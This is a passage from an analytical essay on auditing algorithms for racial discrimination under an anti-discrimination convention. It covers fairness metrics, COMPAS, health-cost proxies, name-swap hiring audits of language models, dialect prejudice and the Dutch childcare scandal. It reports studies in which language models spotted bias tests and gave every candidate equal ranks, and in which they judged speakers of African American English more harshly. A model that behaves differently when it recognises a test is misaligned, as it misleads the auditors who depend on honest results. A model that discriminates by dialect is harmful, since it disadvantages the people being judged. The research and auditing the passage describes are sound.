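Precision is the share of flagged claims that have an irregularity. Recall is the share of all irregularities that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags.

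The city and a claimant in group B could each make a correct argument from the table. The city could defend its model by pointing out that a flag means the same thing for both groups, since a caseworker who opens a flagged file will find an irregularity three times in ten whichever group the claimant belongs to. The claimant could answer that people in group B with correct claims are 1.79 times as likely to lose payments as people in group A with correct claims.

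### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The disagreement comes from the base rates. In group B the model catches 70 per cent of 1,200 irregularities, which is 840. At a precision of 30 per cent, every three correct flags come with seven wrong ones, so there must be 1,960 wrong flags. These fall on the 18,800 people in group B with correct claims, or 10.4 per cent of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the general relation:

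False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall, the last two terms are identical. The first term (0.042 for group A and 0.064 for group B) still differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong flags or catches nothing.

The city can choose which measure is unequal between the groups. If it kept precision at 30 per cent and lowered group B's false positive rate to group A's 5.8 per cent, it could catch only 39 per cent of the irregularities in group B. If it gave group B the same recall and false positive rate as group A, precision in group B would rise to about 40 per cent. A flag would then be stronger evidence against someone in group B, and a caseworker who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

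Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability of having some trait. They set three conditions. A score must mean the same in each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people scored at 30 per cent in either group have the trait. People with the trait must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the trait is equally common in both. Coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the model with caseworkers would not avoid the problem.

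Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

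Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was about the same for both races. ProPublica answered that this was how the tool looked to its customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals. Chouldechova found that both sides had described the tool accurately. In a data set of 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, so a tool with equal precision was bound to have unequal error rates.

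Base rates alone could not show whether the tool was fair. Chouldechova also compared defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of earlier offences and the same severity of charge. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before adjusting for these factors. The recorded base rates may also be wrong, because police fail to identify many offenders. If they catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the data will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

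*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the two-year data set behind the dispute had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changed the tool's precision but had little effect on its false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held. Auditors have a practical reason, then, not to rely on precision alone when the records may contain too many or too few confirmed cases.

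The mathematics rules out exact equality on every measure but leaves a great deal of room to reduce a gap, so it does not excuse every disparity. If the fraud model had the same recall in both groups, at 60 per cent, group B's false positive rate would fall from 10.4 to 8.9 per cent with no change in precision. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in precision opened up a wide range of possible error rates. A deployer could reduce the gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but that would mean openly using ethnicity, which raises legal difficulties under the Convention.

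### Which measure fits the words of the Convention

The Convention's test is whether a measure impairs the enjoyment of a right "on an equal footing". Wrongly suspending a correct claim withholds money the claimant is entitled to, which impairs their right to social security. The false positive rate measures how often this happens in each group to people with the same entitlement, and it is the standard measure closest to the Convention's wording. Precision is more useful to a caseworker deciding whether a flag is worth investigating.

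Chouldechova connects the false positive rate to harm. If everyone above a cut-off receives the same penalty, the difference in average penalty between the innocent members of two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a wrong flag costs a claimant three months' payments, people with correct claims in group B lose about four more days' benefit on average than those in group A. About 860 more people in group B lose three months' payments than would at group A's rate, but the average makes this harm look mild because it spreads the loss over 18,800 people.

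The flag rate still belongs in the audit because the city suspends payments before anyone has checked the files, and someone who misreported a small amount may be owed most of the benefit. Recall matters too. The model catches 70 per cent of irregularities in group B but only 60 per cent in group A, so even among people who did misreport something, those in group B are more likely to have their payments suspended.

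An auditor needs to know which unflagged claims were correct to calculate the exact false positive rate. When irregularities are rare, however, the auditor can approximate it by dividing the number of wrong flags in each group by the number of claimants in that group. This gives 5.6 per cent for A and 9.8 per cent for B, close to the true rates. The auditor cannot approximate recall this way, because it depends on irregularities that nobody has found.

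A second objection is that unequal base rates can produce unequal false positive rates even if the developer did nothing wrong. They can, but under the Court's test this helps explain a disparity and does not remove it. The auditor can report the false positive rates as the effect and then calculate how much of the gap the base rates account for. This calculation is exact here because precision is equal for both groups. The base rates alone would make group B's false positive rate 1.53 times group A's, and the difference in recall raises this to 1.79. A single cut-off will often catch more of the irregularities in a group with more high scores, so the city may be able to explain the rest as well. It would have to show this from the scores, since the Court expected Russia's explanation for the fall in Ukrainian-language schooling to account for the full change.

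Ashwini K.P.'s discussion of reoffending scores also concentrates on wrong flags. It includes the finding that a tool wrongly labelled people of African descent as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people, but not the tool's precision. That emphasis suits a treaty about the enjoyment of rights, but a state reading only those figures would not learn that its choice of measure could reverse the conclusion about whether the tool discriminates.

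### When the model predicts the wrong thing

In some systems a high score brings help, and the harm falls on the people the model passes over, so recall becomes the more important measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a real counterpart to Eidelson's example of a hospital that predicts costs to choose patients for extra care. Outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial model works, but this team had data on a live algorithm that health systems across the United States were using to find patients with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

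The researchers compared signs of uncontrolled illness in Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The disparity arose from the choice to predict cost. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm learned this spending pattern correctly and therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

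Cost also looked like a good substitute for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. An auditor who checked the scores only against later spending could have concluded that the algorithm worked equally well for both races. The researchers found the disparity by checking the scores against illness, which was what the hospitals cared about.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. The review adds that the researchers later built a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate. The original algorithm had accurately predicted the wrong thing, and correcting it did not require a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

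The fraud model could have the same fault. "Irregularity" includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. Suppose half of the irregularities the model catches in group A are deliberate, but only a quarter of those in group B, where more people have trouble with the forms. The model's precision for irregularities is still 30 per cent in both groups, but its precision for fraud is 15 per cent in group A and 7.5 per cent in group B. If the city bought the model to find fraud, its claim that a flag means the same for everyone is false.

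### Why swapping names does not measure an effect

Many recent audits test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some employers now use these models to screen job applications. Researchers often give a model two applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and one typical of white Americans, and see whether the decision changes. Economists developed this method to test human employers. In a well-known American experiment, applications with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

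A name swap measures whether a model's output changes when only the name does, but the Convention's effects test concerns outcomes for real groups, whose applications differ in other ways too. The fraud model does not use names, so swapping them would change nothing, yet it would still flag 14 per cent of group B and 8 per cent of group A. A hiring model that does not use names could also reject more applicants from group B because it gives higher scores to people with an unbroken record of permanent work.

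In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus make the related point that name-swap experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few other aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change in an experiment. But if swapping the name does change the decision, that is strong evidence that the decision was "based on" a listed ground, because nothing else in the application was different.

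The results of these tests conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an audit of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names, and another audit in which Black women received the least favourable advice. Two larger or more tightly controlled hiring tests from 2026 found little or no remaining disadvantage for Black applicants.

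Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications each, based on some 6,000 real job postings. The models decided, yes or no, whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a wider gap than the 1.6 points that a large experiment had found among human recruiters at major American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no detectable gap.

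Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. That would fit the pattern, but the study did not test it, and its evidence of an earlier bias against Black applicants comes from only one model. The averages also hide considerable sensitivity to names, which matters to any applicant who loses an interview because of one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers to the two applications in about 15 per cent of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

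Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out an average gap of one point across the five models.

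This partly conflicts with the preference for Black-sounding names in the larger study, where Qwen3.5-397B, which both teams tested, favoured them by about one point. An average over five models could hide a small gap in one of them, and the teams also used different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each field, and warn that their results may not apply when a model infers race from dialect or a photograph instead of a name.

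Their most useful findings for auditors are about how to test for bias. When a model ranked four candidates, being first on the list helped at least as much as belonging to any racial group. When the comparison of identical applications was obvious, the models almost always identified it as a test for bias and gave every candidate the same rank. In one part of the study, Black applicants at first appeared to do much worse under a reworded prompt, but the two groups had been given different applications. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared matching applications. An audit of real decisions avoids the risk that a model will identify the test, but it must account for differences between applications that an experimenter could have removed.

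The wording of a job advert can also reverse the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, and stated each candidate's race instead of implying it with a name. Adverts with inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while adverts that stressed cultural fit led some to mark those candidates down. An employer who rewrites an advert after testing a model with it would need to run the test again.

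## Proxies for race and the justification of a disparity

Once an auditor has measured a disparity, the city will want to explain it. Suppose the auditor traces the whole gap in the fraud model to one input, whether a claimant sends money abroad. The model flags 6 per cent of claimants who don't send money abroad and 26 per cent of those who do, and these rates are the same in both groups. But 10 per cent of group A send money abroad, compared with 40 per cent of group B.

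| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with foreign transfers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged (26%) | 2,080 | 2,080 |
| Claimants without foreign transfers | 72,000 | 12,000 |
| Flagged (6%) | 4,320 | 720 |
| All flagged | 6,400 (8%) | 2,800 (14%) |

The city could argue that this settles the matter, because two claimants with the same transfers are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their ethnicity. A claimant from group B could answer that people in the group send money abroad because their parents and cousins live there, so the model is indirectly selecting them by origin. Both might call the transfers a "proxy", but the word has at least four meanings, with different consequences for an audit.

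### What people mean by a proxy

In the broadest sense, a proxy is any input correlated with race. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), a non-binding text on equality and AI, says that discrimination by proxy can rest on seemingly neutral information "related to or correlated with a protected characteristic". Foreign transfers qualify, since group B makes up a fifth of all claimants but half of those who send money abroad. Rent and family size would probably qualify too. An auditor can use this definition to choose which inputs to examine, but not to show that anything is wrong, because most useful inputs correlate with ethnicity to some extent.

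In a narrower sense, a proxy is an input that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with race. In the earlier figures, 4 per cent of claims in group A and 6 per cent in group B contain an irregularity. Suppose that, within each group, the rate is the same for people who send money abroad and people who don't. If the city pools the groups, it will still find irregularities in 5 per cent of claims with transfers and 4.3 per cent of the rest, because group B makes up half of the people who send money abroad and only a seventh of everyone else. A model trained on the pooled data would treat transfers as a warning sign, although they indicate only that a claimant is more likely to belong to group B.

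An auditor who knows each claimant's group can check for this by comparing people with and without transfers inside each group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, attributes this definition to the US Federal Reserve and objects that it depends on the prediction task, so the same input could be a proxy in one model but not in another. That is inconvenient for a lender with hundreds of models, but less of a problem for an auditor examining one model with one purpose.

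A pattern as weak as 5 against 4.3 per cent would not normally produce flag rates of 26 and 6 per cent. If the auditor found no stronger pattern, they would next examine the training data. Perhaps caseworkers used to open files with foreign transfers more often than others and so found more irregularities in them, in which case the model would be predicting where caseworkers had looked.

Other inputs are proxies because race or ethnic origin helps to cause them. A surname, a first language and a monthly payment to a grandmother abroad all depend on where a family came from. Such an input may predict irregularities well within each group, so the comparison within groups would not expose it as a proxy. The difficulty is that this sense of "proxy" is very broad. Irregular work can be an effect of ethnic origin if employers have refused people permanent jobs because of it, and poor health can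 be an effect of irregular work. If an auditor traced causes back far enough, almost no disparity would have an explanation unrelated to ethnicity.

Finally, a proxy can be an input that someone chose in order to sort people by race, as American lenders did with neighbourhoods. The purpose makes it a proxy, and the correlation with race need only be good enough to serve that purpose. If a manager at the city had proposed foreign transfers as a way to catch group B, the measure would be discriminatory by purpose under the Convention, and no statistical explanation would change that. Another city could use the same input for an innocent reason.

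One input can be a proxy in several of these senses. Foreign transfers correlate with ethnic origin and are partly caused by it. Before it bought the model, the city should have found out whether they predict anything else.

### Why deleting race does not remove it

The fraud model has never had ethnicity as an input, yet it flags group B at 1.75 times the rate of group A. If transfers predict irregularities only through their link to ethnicity, the model gives them weight because ethnicity was left out. Had the developer included each claimant's group during training, the model would have attributed the difference in irregularities to the group and given transfers no weight. The developer could then have scored every claimant with the same value for ethnicity. That would remove this kind of proxy, but it requires ethnic data that the developer may not have or may be legally barred from using.

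Models can also detect race in material where people see no trace of it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models reading chest X-rays scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Predictions from age, sex, diagnosis and body size together scored only about 0.65, so the models were not just recognising heavier or sicker patients. In most cases, one ninth of the image gave almost the same result as the whole. No single region contained the information, so a hospital could not remove it by cutting out part of the image.

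Researchers still disagree about what the models detect. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the ability largely to non-biological confounders. However, its own classifier separated white from Asian patients with only about 75 per cent accuracy, so it may have missed some of what the stronger models use. The cause matters less to an auditor, because the information reaches the model either way.

Text carries the same kind of information. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports that language models inferred ethnicity from American voters' names with up to 84.7 per cent accuracy, without additional training. Adding details such as party registration raised this to 86.7 per cent. A city that removed the ethnicity column from a file but left the names would therefore remove very little of the information about ethnicity.

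But a model that can infer race does not necessarily use it. Gichoya and colleagues say that the ability is not the important issue. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients, but notes that such disparities tend to disappear after controls for age, sex and the mix of diseases. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, however, describes a model for detecting enlarged hearts that did rely on race. The researchers trained many versions that encoded race to different degrees, and found that the differences in error rates between Black and white patients depended strongly on the degree of encoding.

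That experiment is a good example for auditors because it changes the amount of racial information and measures the effect on errors. It requires retraining the system, which an outside auditor can rarely do. Another approach is to look inside a model. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identified internal features associated with African American ethnicity in language models reading hospital discharge summaries, then strengthened those features to see whether the models became more likely to predict that a patient would be belligerent. This too requires access to the model itself.

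### Measuring how much an input reveals

Lenders in the United States already screen their inputs for proxies, often by checking which ones correlate strongly with race. Sharma argues that an average correlation misses inputs that reveal a great deal about a few people. In one simulation, 1 per cent of people had a certain trait, and about 92 per cent of those who had it belonged to the protected group. The correlation between trait and group was only 0.19, because the trait did not help predict which group the other 99 per cent belonged to.

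The same problem occurs in a well-known set of American census records. A common measure of association rated birth in the United States as more informative than birth in China, India or Vietnam about whether someone was of Asian or Pacific Islander origin. Birth in Vietnam is far stronger evidence of an individual's origin, but the measure rated it lower because few people in the data were born there.

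Sharma's test therefore finds the value of an input at which the protected group is most concentrated and measures how much more common that value is among members than among everyone else. Foreign transfers are four times as common in group B as in group A (40 per cent against 10), so they count as evidence of strength four. They are a proxy if the auditor sets the limit at three, which Sharma describes as the conventional level for evidence worth reporting, but not at 19, the limit Sharma uses for illustration. To reach 19, group B would have to make up about 83 per cent of the people who send money abroad, and it makes up 50.

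The Convention does not specify the right limit, and Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation. Sharma suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would make the test consistent, but it would also build in what lenders have tolerated in the past, since credit scores differ considerably between racial groups. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that paid for the research and has patents pending on the methods, and acknowledges that the paper takes a lender's perspective.

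The test also examines only one input at a time, and Sharma warns that several inputs together can reveal a claimant's group even when none does so alone. Suppose a claimant has ten unrelated traits, each one and a half times as common in group B as in group A. Every trait would pass even the stricter limit of three, but together they make it about 94 per cent likely that the claimant belongs to group B.

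Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A second model, trained with group data, alters the input so that it reveals less about group membership. In a test on predicting Californians' incomes, education was a proxy for one small racial category, and removing education made the predictions slightly worse. Adjusting it instead kept between about half and nine tenths of the accuracy that removal would have lost, depending on the strength of the adjustment. This could help a deployer that wants to keep a useful input. But the method only limits what that input reveals, so the disparity in outcomes could remain if other inputs carry the same information.

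### Dialect as a proxy

A fraud model that takes only numbers as input can't detect a claimant's dialect. But if the city added a language model to read the letters in which claimants explain a change of income, the way a claimant writes could affect the result.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this with 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They presented short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked the models about the writer. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two texts had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race. The models matched writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 62.1 per cent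 for standard English. For defendants said to have committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

When the researchers asked about race openly, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans only with favourable adjectives. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice, and training on human feedback did not significantly change that prejudice. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. The trials were artificial, since no court convicts on a single text, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real decision.

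Human feedback may have failed to help partly because of the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models agreed with human preferences less often when the text was in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and often gave such text lower scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored continuing in standard English even when the user was writing in the dialect.

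Studies of newer models mostly confirm that the prejudice persists, but they are less clear about how much it matters. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same pairs of texts on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one text at a time, the disadvantage for African American English was mostly small to moderate. It grew when they rated both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This increase matters for systems that rank applicants against one another.

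Contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, at least in side-by-side comparisons. But the two studies measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues compared responses to dialect with responses to open questions about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues attached a dialect label to a text and asked for ratings of its content. When a model rates an informal tweet as "unsophisticated", the rating may reflect the register of the text more than a bias against the person who wrote it.

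*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to housing and to two varieties of Nigerian English. The study presented the same 260 statements in each variety and measured how strongly ten openly available models associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady". On average, the models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to negative words more than they did standard American English. The effects were small, and only modestly larger than those found when the researchers replaced dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue. For Pidgin, opposite words such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which looks more like confusion than a coherent stereotype. The study measured word probabilities and did not test any decision about a tenant.

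Its most interesting result for the Convention is that the models linked Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, to negative words less often than they did standard American English. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English share a national origin, so origin alone cannot explain why the models treated them differently. A deployer could cite this to argue that its model responds to the prestige of the writing. But people who write in a stigmatised variety still belong disproportionately to particular ethnic groups, and the effects test concerns what happens to them.

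*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) is the study closest to the city's situation. Kearney and colleagues placed about 8,000 real conversations between people and chatbots before questions that should have had the same answer for everyone, including whether the user qualified for a US government benefit. Both models tested, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, in some subject areas on more than half of the questions. That figure counts statistically significant differences of any size. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the models may have been reacting to what people had talked about. Kearney and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no significant difference between dialects in recommendations of universities and places to live.

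These newer studies relied mainly on small or openly available models, so they are weak evidence about the most capable commercial ones. But they add another reason why swapping names is not enough, since a model could treat two names identically and still respond differently to the way people with those names write.

### Whether transfers explain the gap or carry ethnic origin

Arithmetically, transfers account for the fraud model's entire gap. It is harder to say whether they are unrelated to national or ethnic origin, as the Court's exception requires.

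The International Court of Justice has treated political opinion as separate from ethnicity but has linked language to it. It said that restrictions on a language may "in certain situations manifest" a distinction based on descent or on national or ethnic origin.

Sending money abroad, like political activity, is something a person decides to do, and 8,000 people in group A do it too. If the auditor compares only people engaged in similar conduct, as the Court did for Crimean Tatar leaders, the city wins, because the model flags 26 per cent of senders in each group. But people do not choose the country where their grandparents live. The Court understands origin as a bond to a national or ethnic group at birth, and regular payments to family abroad often result directly from that bond.

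Group B's best argument comes from the schooling claim. Any family in Crimea that wanted lessons in Ukrainian faced the same reduction in places, whatever its ethnicity. Russia still lost the claim because the reduction fell on ethnic Ukrainians, whose identity was closely connected to the language. By the same reasoning, the city should not be excused merely because its model treats everyone who sends money abroad alike.

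The transfers should probably count as a proxy for ethnic origin when they go to family in the group's country of origin, and the city should then have to justify using them. The Court might disagree, as it did when Ukraine complained about Crimea's citizenship rules. An auditor could narrow the disagreement by finding out where the money goes. If group B's transfers were mostly payments to online shops or foreign landlords, the connection with ethnic origin would be much weaker.

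This reasoning works only because a single input is in dispute in the example. A model with thousands of inputs might spread the same information over bank charges, phone bills and the timing of purchases, each with a tiny weight. If the auditor removed transfers and retrained the model, the remaining inputs could supply the same information and leave the gap almost unchanged. It would then be hard to say either that the decision was "based on" transfers or that it was not based on ethnic origin.

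The auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by treating the whole score as the measure, much as Ukraine won its schooling claim without isolating a single decision. If the developer can't find a source for the gap that is unrelated to race among the model's thousands of inputs, the city has not explained the gap. Without this rule, a deployer could escape the test by buying a model too complicated to examine.

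### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A real benefits office has used a risk factor much closer to ethnic origin than foreign transfers are. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded that they repay whole years of benefit because of small paperwork errors, which pushed many families into serious debt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

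The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority's risk model used whether an applicant was Dutch as one factor in selecting applications for checks. Officials also used nationality to look for organised fraud, and they had kept records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality long after they should have deleted them. The regulator called this use of the data unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

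That finding rested on data protection law. A case under the Convention would be more complicated, because the Netherlands could argue that an input recording only whether someone is Dutch concerns current nationality, which the Court does not count as national origin.

A model that scored Dutch citizens by their second nationality would come close to using national origin itself, because it would distinguish among citizens by a fact that reflects where their parents came from. For example, a Dutch citizen born in Rotterdam to Moroccan parents normally acquires Moroccan nationality through them and has almost no way to give it up.

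The use of nationality is also hard to justify under the necessity test. Officials had to know whether a foreign applicant was living lawfully in the country, because entitlement depended on it. But this was a yes-or-no question they could check directly, without treating nationality as a general sign of dishonesty.

### Justifying a disparity

A city has to justify its model if it can't find an explanation for the disparity that is unrelated to race, or if the auditor follows the Committee and requires a justification in any case. The city has to show that it has a legitimate aim, that the model serves that aim, that no less harmful method would achieve it, and that the benefit is worth the harm.

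The aim is usually the easiest part of the justification. Protecting public money is legitimate, but the city should state precisely what the model is meant to detect, because that determines which alternatives are relevant. A model meant to detect deliberate fraud requires a different justification from one meant to detect any mistake on a form.

The fraud model serves the aim of finding irregularities. Of its 9,200 flags, 2,760 are correct, whereas 9,200 checks chosen by lottery would find about 405 irregularities. These figures support using the model as a whole, but they don't show whether it needs foreign transfers as an input. To defend that input, the city would have to retrain the model without it and count how many more irregularities the model missed. If the difference were small, the input would be hard to defend.

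Necessity also covers what the city does after a flag. In the earlier example, the city could request payslips while payments continued. This might remove most of the harm even if the flag rates stayed at 8 and 14 per cent, because a wrongly flagged claimant would spend an hour on paperwork instead of losing three months' income. Changing the letter sent to flagged claimants may also be cheaper than changing the model, which is where people who build models tend to look for the solution.

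Even a necessary measure can be disproportionate. For every three irregularities the model finds, seven people with correct claims lose their payments. That might be defensible if a typical irregularity were a false identity that had drawn benefits for years, but not if most were unreported overtime worth less than the cost of a suspension.

The date of the evidence also matters, because the International Court of Justice is cautious about material that a party prepares specially for a case and prefers evidence from the time of the events. A memo written before the purchase that compares three models and explains the choice would therefore be more persuasive than one written after the first complaint. In its recommendation, the Council of Europe goes further and asks states to apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, notably where a claimant alleges that the developer or deployer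 did nothing to prevent bias.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Suppose the developer can offer the city another model that makes the same number of flags but distributes them differently.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A flagged | 6,400 (8%) | 7,200 (9%) |
| Group B flagged | 2,800 (14%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| All flagged | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Irregular cases found | 2,760 | 2,640 |
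| Wrong flags | 6,440 | 6,560 |
| Precision | 30% | 28.7% |

The alternative reduces the ratio between the groups' flag rates from 1.75 to 1.11. It misses 120 irregularities that the current model finds, a loss of about 4 per cent. If an average irregularity cost the city 1,000 euros, the change would cost 120,000 euros. It would also mean that 800 fewer people in group B had their payments suspended. Because that improvement is not trivial, the city would need a good reason to keep the current model under a proportionality test.

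Alternatives like this are more common than one might expect. Inputs such as a claimant's rent, bank balance and work history contain overlapping information, so different combinations usually give similar accuracy. Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as which old claims to learn from and which random numbers to start with. Computer scientists call the resulting range of similarly accurate models "model multiplicity". Two such models may give the same results in obvious cases but different results for thousands of people close to the cut-off, where the evidence is weak. Accuracy hardly changes when those people swap places, but the share from each group can change a great deal.

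The heart study found this in practice. Its versions of the model varied in how evenly their errors fell on Black and white patients, and some were fairer with no apparent loss of clinical performance. This may not be true of every task. In the fraud example, making the model fairer has a real downside, which would grow if the city insisted on exactly equal flag rates.

Some lenders and lawyers object that a less accurate model does not meet the business objective and so is not an alternative. Sharma notes that practitioners who make this argument can define the objective however they like. A city that defined its objective as "finding 2,760 irregularities" would rule out every alternative except a better model. Courts and auditors should therefore look at the purpose behind the number, which here is to protect public money. The city already accepts missing 1,640 irregularities because checking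 every claim would cost too much.

A more technical objection is that a long search can find a model that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose the developer tests 100 candidates on 10,000 old claims, a fifth of them from group B. Chance would typically move each measured gap by about 0.8 percentage points. If these errors were independent across candidates, the luckiest candidate would look about 2 points better than it was. The problem is usually smaller because similar models tested on the same claims share many of their errors. The developer should still confirm the result on claims not used in the search.

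The search also has no natural end. A claimant can always say that another model might have been better, and a small city can't train models indefinitely. This is a strong objection to requiring developers to find the best possible model, but a weak one to requiring a reasonable search, since they already train and compare many versions to improve accuracy. Recording the gap between groups for each version adds little work if group data are available.

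Opponents of effects tests also object that choosing a model by its results for different racial groups is a decision based on race, and they compare it with New Haven's decision to throw out its promotion test. The cases differ because New Haven discarded results that particular firefighters had already earned. A developer who chooses between models before using either takes nothing from an identifiable person, and the chosen model applies the same formula to everyone. But the choice still takes ethnicity into account, and courts that distrust any use of ethnicity may not accept the distinction. The Convention is easier to reconcile with a search for a less discriminatory model, because it requires states to review policies for discriminatory effects, which they can't do without comparing groups.

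The most serious objection to the alternative model is that it moves part of the harm to other people. If its precision is the same in both groups, wrong flags in group B fall from 1,960 to about 1,430, while those in group A rise from 4,480 to about 5,130. The false positive rates would be much closer, at 6.7 and 7.6 per cent, but about 650 more people in group A with correct claims would lose their payments, and there would be about 120 more wrong flags in total. The city could avoid this trade-off by checking files before it stops anyone's payments. Before recommending a different model, an auditor should ask why the city has not done so.

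## Auditing with inferred race

Comparing groups A and B requires knowing who belongs to each, but the city may never have asked its claimants. US law generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race except on a mortgage application. When race is not recorded, auditors often infer it, usually from a name and an address, and give each person a label or a probability. An auditor can use inferred race to estimate a disparity, but errors in the inference can make the disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

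### From a surname and an address to a probability

The most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial differences in care. It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

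P(r | s, g) = [P(r | s) × P(g | r)] ÷ [the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′]

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname, g is an area, and P(r | s) is the probability that someone with surname s belongs to group r.

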